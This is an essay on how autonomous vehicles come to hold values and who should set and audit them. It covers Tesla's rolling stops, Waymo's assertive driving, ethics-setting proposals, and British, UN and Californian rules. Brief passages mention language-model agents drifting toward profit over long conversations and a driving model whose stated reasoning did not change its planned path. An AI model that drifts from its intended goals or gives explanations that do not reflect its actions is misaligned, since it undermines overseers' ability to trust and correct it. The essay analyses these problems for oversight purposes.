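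All these models are old by now, and both studies gave agents a stark choice between two goals, which driving rarely does. The results are still useful for deciding what to test in cars. A car that has to take a family home at a normal pace after driving them briskly to a hospital is in a similar position to the agents that pursued profit for a while and then failed to undo it. Giving a new assistant the previous version's conversation log, in which the car gave in to a pushy passenger, would resemble the takeover test. Waymo's assistant cannot steer or change the route, so its passengers are not exposed to this kind of drift for now. A driving network that sees only the last few seconds of video also lacks the long conversation in which such drift could develop.

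### Tesla's rolling stops

On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to the small group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving beta. It allowed their cars to pass through some junctions without stopping where the law required every driver to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed, lists seven conditions:

1. The driver had enabled the feature in the profile settings.
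2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility.
7. Every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

NHTSA met with Tesla about the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles. An over-the-air update began disabling the feature in early February. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

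Insurance Journal (2022) reports a disagreement over whether Tesla's rolling-stop feature was a defect. Elon Musk said that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the view was clear. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids selling vehicles with unreasonable safety risks, including unsafe "intentional design choices". The feature also appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop.

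Many human drivers would make Musk's argument, and the conditions required more care than most of those drivers take. However, two of the conditions depended on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop matters most when a driver has missed somebody. Tesla's beta also grew from a few thousand users at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 by the following January, so behaviour that began in a small trial soon affected far more junctions.

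Tesla wrote its rolling-stop exception deliberately, gave it a speed limit and let drivers opt in, so it was not a case of drift. Because the exception was explicit, NHTSA could ask about it and Tesla could switch it off. A rolling stop that a network has learned from recordings of human driving has no written list of conditions and no setting that turns it off.

The problem continued after Tesla disabled the feature. In February 2023 the company recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the beta software. Fortune (2023) reports that the recall notice again listed failing to come to a complete stop, along with going straight from a turn-only lane and not always following speed limits. The old feature should not have been responsible for failures after February 2022. Poor perception, imitation of human drivers or a flaw in the planner could each explain them, and only someone with access to the software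 could tell which.

### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to be known for their politeness, letting anyone else go first at a four-way stop. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, written for The Wall Street Journal, Bindley (2025) reported that people in San Francisco had noticed a change by late 2025. One driver followed two Waymos through a tunnel as they changed lanes at the same time. A pedestrian said a car began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it.

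Waymo had done this on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. In his view, cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane on a street with a double yellow line. The rules forbid crossing the line, but they also forbid obstructing traffic. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

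That policy change had a reason, so overtaking trucks is not drift. Bindley also reports conduct that is harder to explain this way. In September 2025, police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make a U-turn in front of a sign that prohibited it, and a Waymo employee apologised through the speaker. Bindley describes another car setting off from a four-way stop alongside its neighbour instead of waiting its turn, then changing lane seconds later without signalling. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a junction without fully stopping.

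Waymo says that its cars are designed to come to a full stop and to respect the rules of the road. In an NPR interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley added that the company denied intentionally making its cars bend rules. If that is right, nobody chose the U-turn or the missing signal. The car may have failed to see the sign, or the fault may predate the new driving style. Or the cause may be drift, with training for assertiveness weakening habits that nobody meant to change, much as reward training weakened ReCogDrive's compliance with direction. Ludwick declined to comment on particular incidents, and people outside the company cannot tell which explanation is right.

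The public evidence is a few sightings, with no count of violations per mile before and after the change. People had started watching for pushy Waymos, so they may have noticed behavior they would once have ignored.

Waymo responded to safety concerns by saying that its cars had driven 100 million driverless miles and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. This very good record makes it hard to argue that the cars had become dangerous overall. But the figure combines the years before and after they began driving more assertively, so it does not show the effect of that change. It also leaves out violations that injure nobody, including most illegal U-turns.

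### What limits drift, and what gets past

A hard constraint is the most direct defence against drift, but it protects only the behaviour it specifies. A car that must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space can drift from usually leaving 2.2 metres to leaving exactly 1.5 without violating the constraint, though cyclists would notice the difference.

Developers can also penalise a model during training for moving away from a reference version. Yang and colleagues describe this penalty as a common extra term in post-training. It prevents sudden changes, but its effect on gradual ones depends heavily on the reference. In one method, CRAFT, the reference is a running average of the model's own recent versions, so it slowly follows the model. Similarly, if a company accepted any update that shrank the average passing gap by no more than 5 centimetres from the previous release, monthly releases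 could reduce the gap from 1.8 metres to 1.2 in a year without any update failing the check. A fixed reference would catch this, although it would also hold back changes that the company wanted.

The company could freeze the model between reviewed releases. That rules out drift in the weights, but the language models in the trading experiments also had frozen weights, and they still drifted because their conversations grew longer. To freeze a car's behaviour, engineers would also have to fix or regularly reset its record of the passenger's tastes and remarks. A frozen car also becomes outdated when the rules change, for example when a city lowers a speed limit and the car's map still has the old one.

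Regression tests run every new version through the same scenes and compare the results with the previous version's. They catch frequent failures well but can miss rare ones. If an update makes a car roll through 1% of stop signs, a test with 100 stop signs has a 37% chance of missing the fault (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The test would need about 300 signs to have a 95% chance of catching it. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each pass 100 stop signs a day, the same fault would cause 3,000 illegal rolls a day.

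Tests also miss problems they don't measure. NAVSIM's comfort check, for example, has a single pass mark, and Zhu and colleagues found that only 0.14% of drives failed it. In another simulator, reward training made the Plan-R1 model brake and accelerate more abruptly at its worst moments, even as its overall score, road-keeping and compliance with speed limits improved. The researchers also found that a model's gains could reverse when they changed how the simulator carried out the model's planned path. Yang and colleagues recommend checking each component of a score separately and testing a new version on the kinds of hard cases its predecessor failed.

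In update review, a person decides whether to release each update. Once an authorized reviewer has seen and accepted a change in the cars' behavior, it counts as policy rather than drift. But reviewers can accept only the changes they can see, and a summary that reports a better average score does not show that the cars have started driving less carefully. The model's own explanations may not help. On one test scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text that called for emergency braking or a turn, and its planned path stayed the same. Update review also misses anything a car learns from its passenger between releases.

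Review also does not prevent a company from deciding to break a rule. Tesla specified its rolling-stop feature, shipped it in a numbered release and had owners opt in. The feature would have passed any check limited to whether the cars were doing what the company intended.

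## Who has the authority to set a vehicle's values

Tesla's rolling stops were a problem because the company had decided for itself which stop signs its cars could roll through. But a planner needs weights, thresholds or an order of priorities, so somebody has to choose them. That could be the person in the car, the company that makes it, the public, the national government or the city whose streets it uses.

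### A knob for the passenger

In 2017 Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed giving each car an "ethical knob" that its user could set. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) describes its three modes. The altruistic mode favours people outside the car, the impartial mode counts everyone equally, and the egoistic mode favours the passengers. Each mode would have its own insurance arrangements.

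People who drive themselves already choose how much of their own safety to give up for strangers, and they answer for that choice. States do not usually dictate it to citizens. A knob is attractive because it would leave the decision, and at least part of the responsibility, with a person in the car.

Reed and colleagues oppose the knob partly because it burdens the user with responsibility, since an egoistic setting might kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. Defenders could reply that the knob is meant to give users that responsibility. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the developer still has to define what "impartial" makes the car do on a wet road with a cyclist ahead, so the user only chooses among values the company has written.

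In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Gogoll and Müller argue that letting users choose their own car's ethics setting would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. They conclude that a compulsory setting would serve even selfish people better.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you and another person each face a yearly risk of death on the road of 5 in a million when both your cars are impartial. Switching either car to selfish lowers its own passenger's risk by 1 in a million and raises the other person's by 3 in a million. The table gives both risks, with yours first.

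| | Other car impartial | Other car selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car impartial** | 5, 5 | 8, 4 |
| **Your car selfish** | 4, 8 | 7, 7 |

Whichever setting the other person chooses, the selfish setting lowers your own risk, from 5 to 4 if they choose impartial and from 8 to 7 if they choose selfish. The other person reasons the same way, so you both choose selfish and each face a risk of 7. A law that made every car impartial would lower the risk to 5 for both of you.

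The argument is valid for these numbers, but it assumes that the people harmed by selfish cars are mostly in other cars. Suppose that only a fifth of the added harm falls on people in other cars and the rest falls on cyclists and pedestrians, who have no knob to set. When everyone is selfish, each passenger's risk is then 5 − 1 + 0.6 = 4.6, which is lower than 5. Car users as a group now do better with selfish cars, so they no longer face a dilemma. The same is true whenever less than a third of the added harm falls on them. A compulsory setting may still be right in that case, but the reason for it would be fairness to cyclists and pedestrians, because it would no longer be in every passenger's interest.

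The table also assumes that people care only about themselves. Someone who gives a stranger's risk more than a third of the weight of their own would choose the impartial setting unprompted, because the selfish setting lowers their own risk by 1 and raises the risk to others by 3. The social dilemma experiments suggest that many buyers would not choose the impartial setting, at least when death is certain.

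Insurance pricing is an alternative to compulsion. If a person would pay up to £2 a year to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, a £3 insurance surcharge on the egoistic mode would deter them from using it. This fits the separate insurance arrangements in the knob proposal. However, anyone willing to pay £3 could still endanger cyclists, who would receive none of the money unless they were hurt.

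### The company that writes the software

Manufacturers set most of these values today. They understand the system, can change it within days, and often pay when it fails. A company that has to compensate injured cyclists has a reason to design its vehicles to leave cyclists room.

Liability works less well for harms that nobody sues over. Frightened cyclists and drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi have no claim worth bringing. A passenger who finds the car timid, however, can book with a competitor. Waymo's decision to make its cars more assertive may have been good, but it affected how San Franciscans share their streets, and Waymo made it as a product decision.

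Manufacturers may not want this authority. Reed and colleagues, one of whom worked at Jaguar Land Rover, report that developers they talked to wanted clear guidance rather than to make such decisions themselves. They also warn that without guidance, cars of different brands could behave differently in the same difficult situation. A cyclist cannot easily adapt to that, because they would have to recognise the make of a car approaching from behind.

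The proposal leaves some choices to companies. One brand could offer a sporty ride and another a soft one, as long as both kept to the same publicly set limits on risk. Ride style seems the right place for commercial choice, although a sporty ride is not always easy to separate from close passing.

### Asking the public

If companies lack the standing to choose, perhaps the public could be asked directly. The largest attempt, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018), collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

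Visitors to a website chose whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 such scenarios, which varied nine factors: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, crossing legally or illegally, and whether saving them required the car to swerve. Because the website combined these factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

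Respondents most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one.

The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, which fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted mainly of Latin American countries and some with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the East and much stronger in the South. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the South than in the other two clusters. All three clusters had a similar, weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

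The results have serious weaknesses as a guide to what cars should do. Respondents selected themselves by finding a website and playing what felt like a game, and those who gave their details were mostly young, male and college-educated. The forty million answers reduce random error, but they do not correct for the bias from missing people who never visited the site.

The dilemmas were also artificial. Visitors were told who would die and what each person's status was, information no car has, and they had to choose which group to save. In a 2020 reply in *Nature*, Bigman and Gray also let people choose to have the car treat both groups alike, and most did. Some of the apparent preference for saving the young or the successful may therefore have arisen because the original questionnaire did not offer equal treatment as an option.

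The deeper objection is that a survey, even with a perfect sample and realistic scenes, only measures what people prefer. If most people in a country would sacrifice a poor pedestrian to save a rich one, that gives the poor pedestrian no reason to accept the result. Respondents also don't have to defend their answers or hear from anyone on the losing side. Awad and colleagues made a more modest and better use of their findings by offering them as something policymakers should know about.

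Public opinion can also be gathered more slowly, through discussion. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, describes six workshops in three places where members of the public discussed how safe driverless cars should be. The proposed standard was that of a careful and competent driver. Participants found the phrase ambiguous, but they accepted it more readily once they understood that it means better than average. The workshops were far smaller than the Moral Machine, but participants could ask what a question meant before answering it, and some of their answers depended on being able to do so.

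### Governments that set principles

A legislature has a claim to set a vehicle's values that no company or survey has, because voters can remove legislators. Legislatures already set speed limits near schools.

Germany appointed an ethics commission of 14 members, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. They put human life first and forbid weighing people by personal traits such as age, as section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now does. Under the rules, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be acceptable, but those who create the risks of mobility may not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission also held that nobody can standardise decisions in true life-and-death dilemmas beyond ethical doubt.

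Germany was right to keep its ban on using age, even though the ban conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. An old pedestrian can accept a rule that ignores age, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify to that person a rule that counted their age against them.

One of the 20 rules allows vehicles to learn while in use only if this makes driving safer and does not undermine the other rules. That would count against a car that gradually learns to speed for its passenger. However, the commission offers little guidance on the slow cyclist and the late passenger beyond putting safety first.

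China did something similar in July 2025, when its Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research and development on driving automation. These too are general principles for developers, with people and their safety at the centre. Developers in either country still have to turn such principles into numbers.

### A function written by the state

Reed and colleagues want governments to go further and supply the mathematics. They start with two offences, speeding and mounting the pavement, on which the Law Commission of England and Wales had consulted 178 organisations and individuals. Some respondents would never let an automated car speed. Others would allow it for perhaps 5 or 10 seconds to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. None supported letting a car speed at a passenger's request. Most would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid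 a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an ambulance through, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving.

They argue that if experts disagree about two simple rules, nobody will write a rule for every case. A car also cannot work out the right values by copying drivers, because examples of driving do not include the drivers' reasons. So the car needs what they call an ethical goal function, a formula that scores possible actions by how well they serve what society values, with road safety first. The car would use it to choose a speed or to decide whether to drive onto a pavement.

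One proposal would divide the work of setting a vehicle's values between several bodies. An international body, such as the UN's forum on road traffic safety, would define the general form of the function that encodes them. A national ministry would set the specific values after public deliberation and trials in simulation, and an elected minister would be accountable for them. Cars would load a new set of values when they crossed a border. Users could not change the function, and cars could adapt to their passengers only within its limits. The ministry would revise the values as it received evidence from real traffic.

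This puts the decision with people whom voters can dismiss, and it prevents a car from gradually learning to speed. But Reed and colleagues do not write the function, and they say that no ethicist, lawyer or legislator has done so either. It would have to contain numbers like the threshold of 3.5 serious injuries per million manoeuvres in the earlier cyclist example. Such numbers have a precedent, since transport ministries already put a monetary value on preventing a death when they choose which junctions to rebuild. Officials would find them harder to defend after a particular cyclist has died than in a budget.

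Giving all cars the same formula for weighing outcomes would not make them behave alike. Two cars with the same formula will choose differently if one predicts that a cyclist will wobble and the other does not. A ministry that wanted to control how cars behave would also have to check their predictions.

### Britain's ten principles

Britain has chosen principles that a minister will apply, without a formula. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, to which the Secretary of State must have particular regard when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

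1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with emergency services, including by following their instructions
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
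10. suit the territory where it operates

According to the explanation of the tenth principle, data from human drivers used to train driving models should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and obey the rules. A company that trained its cars on all drivers' habits, including rolling stops, would have to justify doing so.

All ten are based on the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act allows a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that driver's, so the government has picked the lowest standard permitted. It argues that this is still well above the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A higher standard would have no agreed definition, would go beyond the draft UN regulation and would probably delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they bring. When an earlier government consulted on the same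 standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

A second paper with the same main title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to a 2025 call for evidence. Several respondents said that a human benchmark could lock in an unambitious standard, and pointed out that people expect far more of trains and aircraft. Some objected that the process relied on manufacturers' own safety cases with too little independent scrutiny, and a few wanted more democratic scrutiny. Seven responses came from developers or manufacturers, eleven from safety and road user groups, and none from a disability group.

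The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, mainly because early fleets will be too small to prove they meet one. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 5 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 15 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Two hundred cars, each covering 30,000 miles a year, would take two and a half years. This is a good reason to have no target when the minister first authorises a vehicle, but not to rule one out permanently, because fleets can eventually cover enough miles. The same consultation paper cites Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles in the United States.

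### Who bears the risk in the British draft

Under the sixth principle, which matters most for the cyclist, a vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and to others, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Without the second requirement, a fall in total injuries could mask a rise for one group. Suppose that 100 car occupants and 20 cyclists are seriously injured in a town each year, and that driverless cars change these figures to 60 and 26. Serious injuries fall by 28% overall, but rise by 30% among cyclists. The draft would presumably count against such cars.

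It does not define "disproportionate". A 2% rise in danger to cyclists might pass if everyone else gained a lot. The test also measures change, so it protects cyclists from becoming worse off but does not require their present share of the danger to be fair. A close pass that frightens a cyclist but rarely hurts one would fall under the seventh principle, which includes being considerate.

The draft leaves out explainability, which the government thinks other parts of the regulatory system can handle better. This view has some merit, since examiners judge human learners by how they drive, and a driving model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. But a test drive covers only the situations that arise in it, so for other situations a regulator needs some idea of why the car does what it does.

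That need is greater because the draft does not rank the ten principles. When an ambulance is stuck behind a car at a red light, the first principle requires the car to stay where it is, while the eighth may favour edging forward. Principles can also conflict when a child runs out and the safest response is a swerve that no one nearby could have predicted. The sixth principle mentions occupants and other road users together without putting either first, so it does not settle which of the ethical knob's three modes to use. No principle mentions the passenger's time or the flow of traffic, which the car weighs against the law on most days.

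A fixed order would have faults too, as the case of an ambulance driving against the traffic showed. The principles are also considerations for a minister, who can weigh them case by case. But a manufacturer's engineers must give the car some way of choosing between the principles before the company applies for authorisation, so the power to rank them returns to the company. The government could keep the flexibility and recover that power by requiring each applicant to submit and defend its order of priorities.

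The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. The government had not published a response by early December. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister, Lightwood (2026), had said that the final version would go to Parliament for approval in 2027.

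### Cities against states

The cities' main argument for having a say is that national principles are general, while the problems the cars cause, such as blocked streets, are local. A city runs the ambulances and trams, knows which junction jams at school time, and hears from residents when something goes wrong.

Cities in California have almost no say over driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. According to a committee report from Los Angeles City Council (2025), cities cannot license the companies or set operating requirements unless state law changes.

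In January 2026 the board of San Diego's transit system voted 12 to 1 to oppose driverless services without local oversight, according to Times of San Diego (2026). It urged the state to restore communities' right to vote on whether driverless cars may operate there. The transit system then protested against Waymo's planned expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block streets or trolley tracks, as they had blocked San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025. It was also concerned that taxi drivers would lose business and that local governments had no authority over these services.

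State officials approved the expansion on 14 August. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the protests raised questions of policy, while the officials could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. Questions about safe driving belonged to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and questions about local control to a separate rulemaking. These answers were procedurally correct, but they meant that the officials could not address a transit operator's concerns about its tracks.

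On 14 September the city council unanimously asked the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (Voice of San Diego, 2026). In November, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported that local transport officials had renewed the demand after a ban on Waymo cars on California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

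Waymo's reply to the protests was that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto, because this would create a patchwork of local regulations. A car that crosses four city limits in one trip can hardly hold four sets of values about how much risk a cyclist should bear. Cities also have interests of their own. San Diego's transit system regulates taxis, and part of its complaint was about competition. The expansion had 29 supporting responses, including from organisations of blind people and two cycling coalitions, and a local veto could have denied those people a service they wanted. (Supporting the service does not mean approving of every pass it makes.)

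The patchwork argument is strong against local vetoes and safety standards but much weaker against local instructions about particular places. Human drivers already cope with speed limits, bus lanes and parking rules that change from street to street, and this should be easier for a car with a map. A state or national government could therefore set the acceptable risk and the minimum distance from cyclists, and cities could decide where robotaxis may stop, which streets they avoid at school time and how far they keep from a fire.

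California has moved a little in this direction. A law that takes effect in 2028 will let local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The blockages after the shooting in Austin lasted only minutes, so they would have fallen below this threshold.

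London has more power than San Diego, but only when a licence is being granted. The London Assembly explains that a national agency licenses driverless passenger services for the Secretary of State, and can later vary, suspend or withdraw a licence, but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, to grant one there. Transport for London may take local policy into account when it decides. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists what it should consider, including delays to buses, danger to people walking and cycling, and access for disabled passengers, since the cars now on trial cannot take wheelchairs. London's transport commissioner, Andy Lord, told the committee there was a risk that national government would cut across the city's devolved powers, Enfield Dispatch reports.

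The committee wants the licensing power itself to pass to Transport for London, which already licenses taxis. Its strongest reason is that consent comes only once, before the service starts, but the cars will keep changing. If a software update six months later made the cars pass cyclists more closely, Transport for London would have to ask the national agency to act.

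## How a vehicle's values and conduct are audited

Transport for London could ask for action over closer passes only if somebody had noticed them. Noticing them takes an audit, a check by someone other than the car's developers. An auditor can examine the company's written policy, the cars' conduct on the road or the objective the driving model has learned, and each needs different evidence.

The written policy is everything the company has specified about how its cars should behave, such as thresholds, priorities and the conditions for an exception. Tesla's policy, for example, set seven conditions for a rolling stop. An auditor needs the documents and proof that the released software uses the same numbers.

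Conduct is what the cars do. Logs, video, tickets and crash reports all provide evidence of it, but an auditor also needs a count of miles or encounters, because forty close passes in a hundred encounters are far more alarming than forty in a million.

The learned objective is whatever the trained network favours, including in situations it has not encountered. To study it, an auditor would need the training data, the rewards and a copy of the model to experiment on. Even then, the network may contain no single number for weighing a minute of delay against a cyclist's safety.

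A car can behave well in tests and still have a bad objective. In the earlier cyclist example, suppose one car gives each minute of delay a weight of 2 and another gives it 2.6. Both give squeezing past a penalty of 9. Waiting three minutes has a penalty of 7 in the first car and 8.8 in the second, so both wait, however many times the test is repeated. On a slightly longer road, the wait is three and a half minutes and its penalty is 8 in the first car and 10.1 in the second, so the second car squeezes past. The same problem arises with the car that learned its passenger's taste for speed but was capped at 3 km/h over the limit. Its conduct stayed constant while its estimate of that taste kept rising.

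Bad conduct doesn't prove that a vehicle has a bad objective, since a car with mud on its camera may cross a line it would avoid if the camera were clean. An auditor also can't rely on the model's explanations alone, because they may have no effect on the path it plans.

### Checks before a car goes into service

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. It replaces a single performance figure that every car must reach.

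For the cyclist, the claim might be that the car always leaves at least 1.5 metres when it passes. The argument would be that the planner rejects any path with a smaller gap and that the sensors measure the gap accurately. The evidence would include the planner's code, measurements on a test track and thousands of simulated passes. An auditor can look for weaknesses in the argument. For example, the planner rejects only paths on which it predicts too small a gap, so the claim also depends on how well the software predicts the cyclist's wobbles.

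The safety case is central to the new UN regulation on automated driving systems. The UN forum WP.29 adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and small four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It is not yet in force, but a UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to enter into force in January 2027, CTV News reports.

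Besides the safety case, the manufacturer will need a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system. Authorities will audit those procedures. The Department for Transport says that the manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report on their performance, and that the regulation calls for an evaluation of the test methods. The cars must record safety-relevant data.

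WP.29 adopted a parallel global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no force in a country until that country puts it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the tests the regulation requires, which take place in simulation, on a test track and on real roads. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. Simulation can test a vehicle against a thousand wobbling cyclists in an afternoon, but they move only in ways the programmer imagined. A track adds real physics but uses dummy cyclists. Public roads have real cyclists, though emergencies there are rare.

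The regulation's main strength is that it still covers the manufacturer's procedures after the sale, when updates may change the car. Its test of "unreasonable risk" is its main weakness for auditing values, because a pass that frightens cyclists but rarely injures one may not count. Much of the evidence also comes from the company being audited. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) it calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

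California now requires a safety case as well as test mileage. Under rules in effect since April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles in each phase of testing before it can offer a service with ordinary cars, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is enough to find common faults, but if a fault never appears in 50,000 miles, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once in about 16,700 miles. It could still occur some 2,000 times a year in a fleet of 1,200 cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year.

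Another approach is to test the car like a learner driver. Two British agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially for pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated vehicles with drivers good enough to begin training as examiners. An examiner can notice hesitant or rude driving that doesn't show up in crash counts, but only on the roads and in the traffic of that test.

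### Britain's yearly assessment

Once self-driving cars are in use in Britain, section 38 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's performance every year, including how far it is consistent with the safety principles now in draft. The Act also creates powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance, and a body to investigate incidents independently. The Department for Transport suggests that the regulator of vehicles in use might consult the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction.

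Unlike a ticket or a crash inquiry, the yearly assessment can catch harm that is spread thinly over thousands of encounters. But it could miss a good deal if it relied on national averages. Suppose one company has a tenth of the fleet's mileage and an update doubles its rate of close passes. The national rate rises by only 10%, which a change in the weather or in the number of cyclists could hide. The minister would need figures by company and by software version, and would need them more than once a year to catch a harmful update in time. The principles will not be final before 2027, so the duty is still untested.

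### A ticket addressed to the manufacturer

When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they couldn't issue a ticket because California law allowed officers to cite only a licensed human driver for a moving violation. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead, under a 2024 statute, AB 1777.

The officer addresses the notice to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the officer may tell the car's remote operator about the notice, then either leaves it where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The notice records the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and the place, and confirms that the automated system was engaged. The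 manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review.

The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must put right, but there is no fixed penalty. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told the Los Angeles Times that the department could restrict or suspend a company's permit if the company did not correct the problem or kept breaking the rules (*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The department can also restrict or suspend the permit if the company fails to hand over a notice on time.

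A notice is more useful for an audit than a fine, at least in principle, because it can lead to a correction in every car that runs the same software, whereas a human's ticket punishes one driver. The California State Assembly's legislative briefing *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV can ask for video and for data on speed, acceleration, braking and steering. Those data show what the car did, but not which alternatives it considered or why it rejected them.

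The same briefing points out that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of a notice, and that it is unclear how an officer could check that the notice arrived. The company is therefore responsible for delivering the evidence against itself. Having police send a duplicate would cost almost nothing and would let the DMV compare their notices with those the company submits.

There seems to be no public count of notices from the first five months, but the California DMV planned to have companies include them in their regular reports. Companies must also report their mileage, so outsiders could then calculate the number of notices per million miles. That rate would still depend on how often police are watching and whether they think the paperwork is worthwhile.

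The new reports also cover cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a human to move them. The DMV previously learned of such stops from social media and the news. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, once waiting 53 minutes on hold. San Francisco later told the state that its own records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency response. It drew partly on stoppage data from Waymo, so the company being examined was again a main source of evidence.

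In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began.

### Closed lanes on Highway 101

Before April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Since then it has also been able to restrict a fleet's size, hours, roads or weather conditions, and in November it took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways.

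Waymo paused its freeway service in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, as Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to correct the fault, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen such cases. By late July the cars were returning to the freeways.

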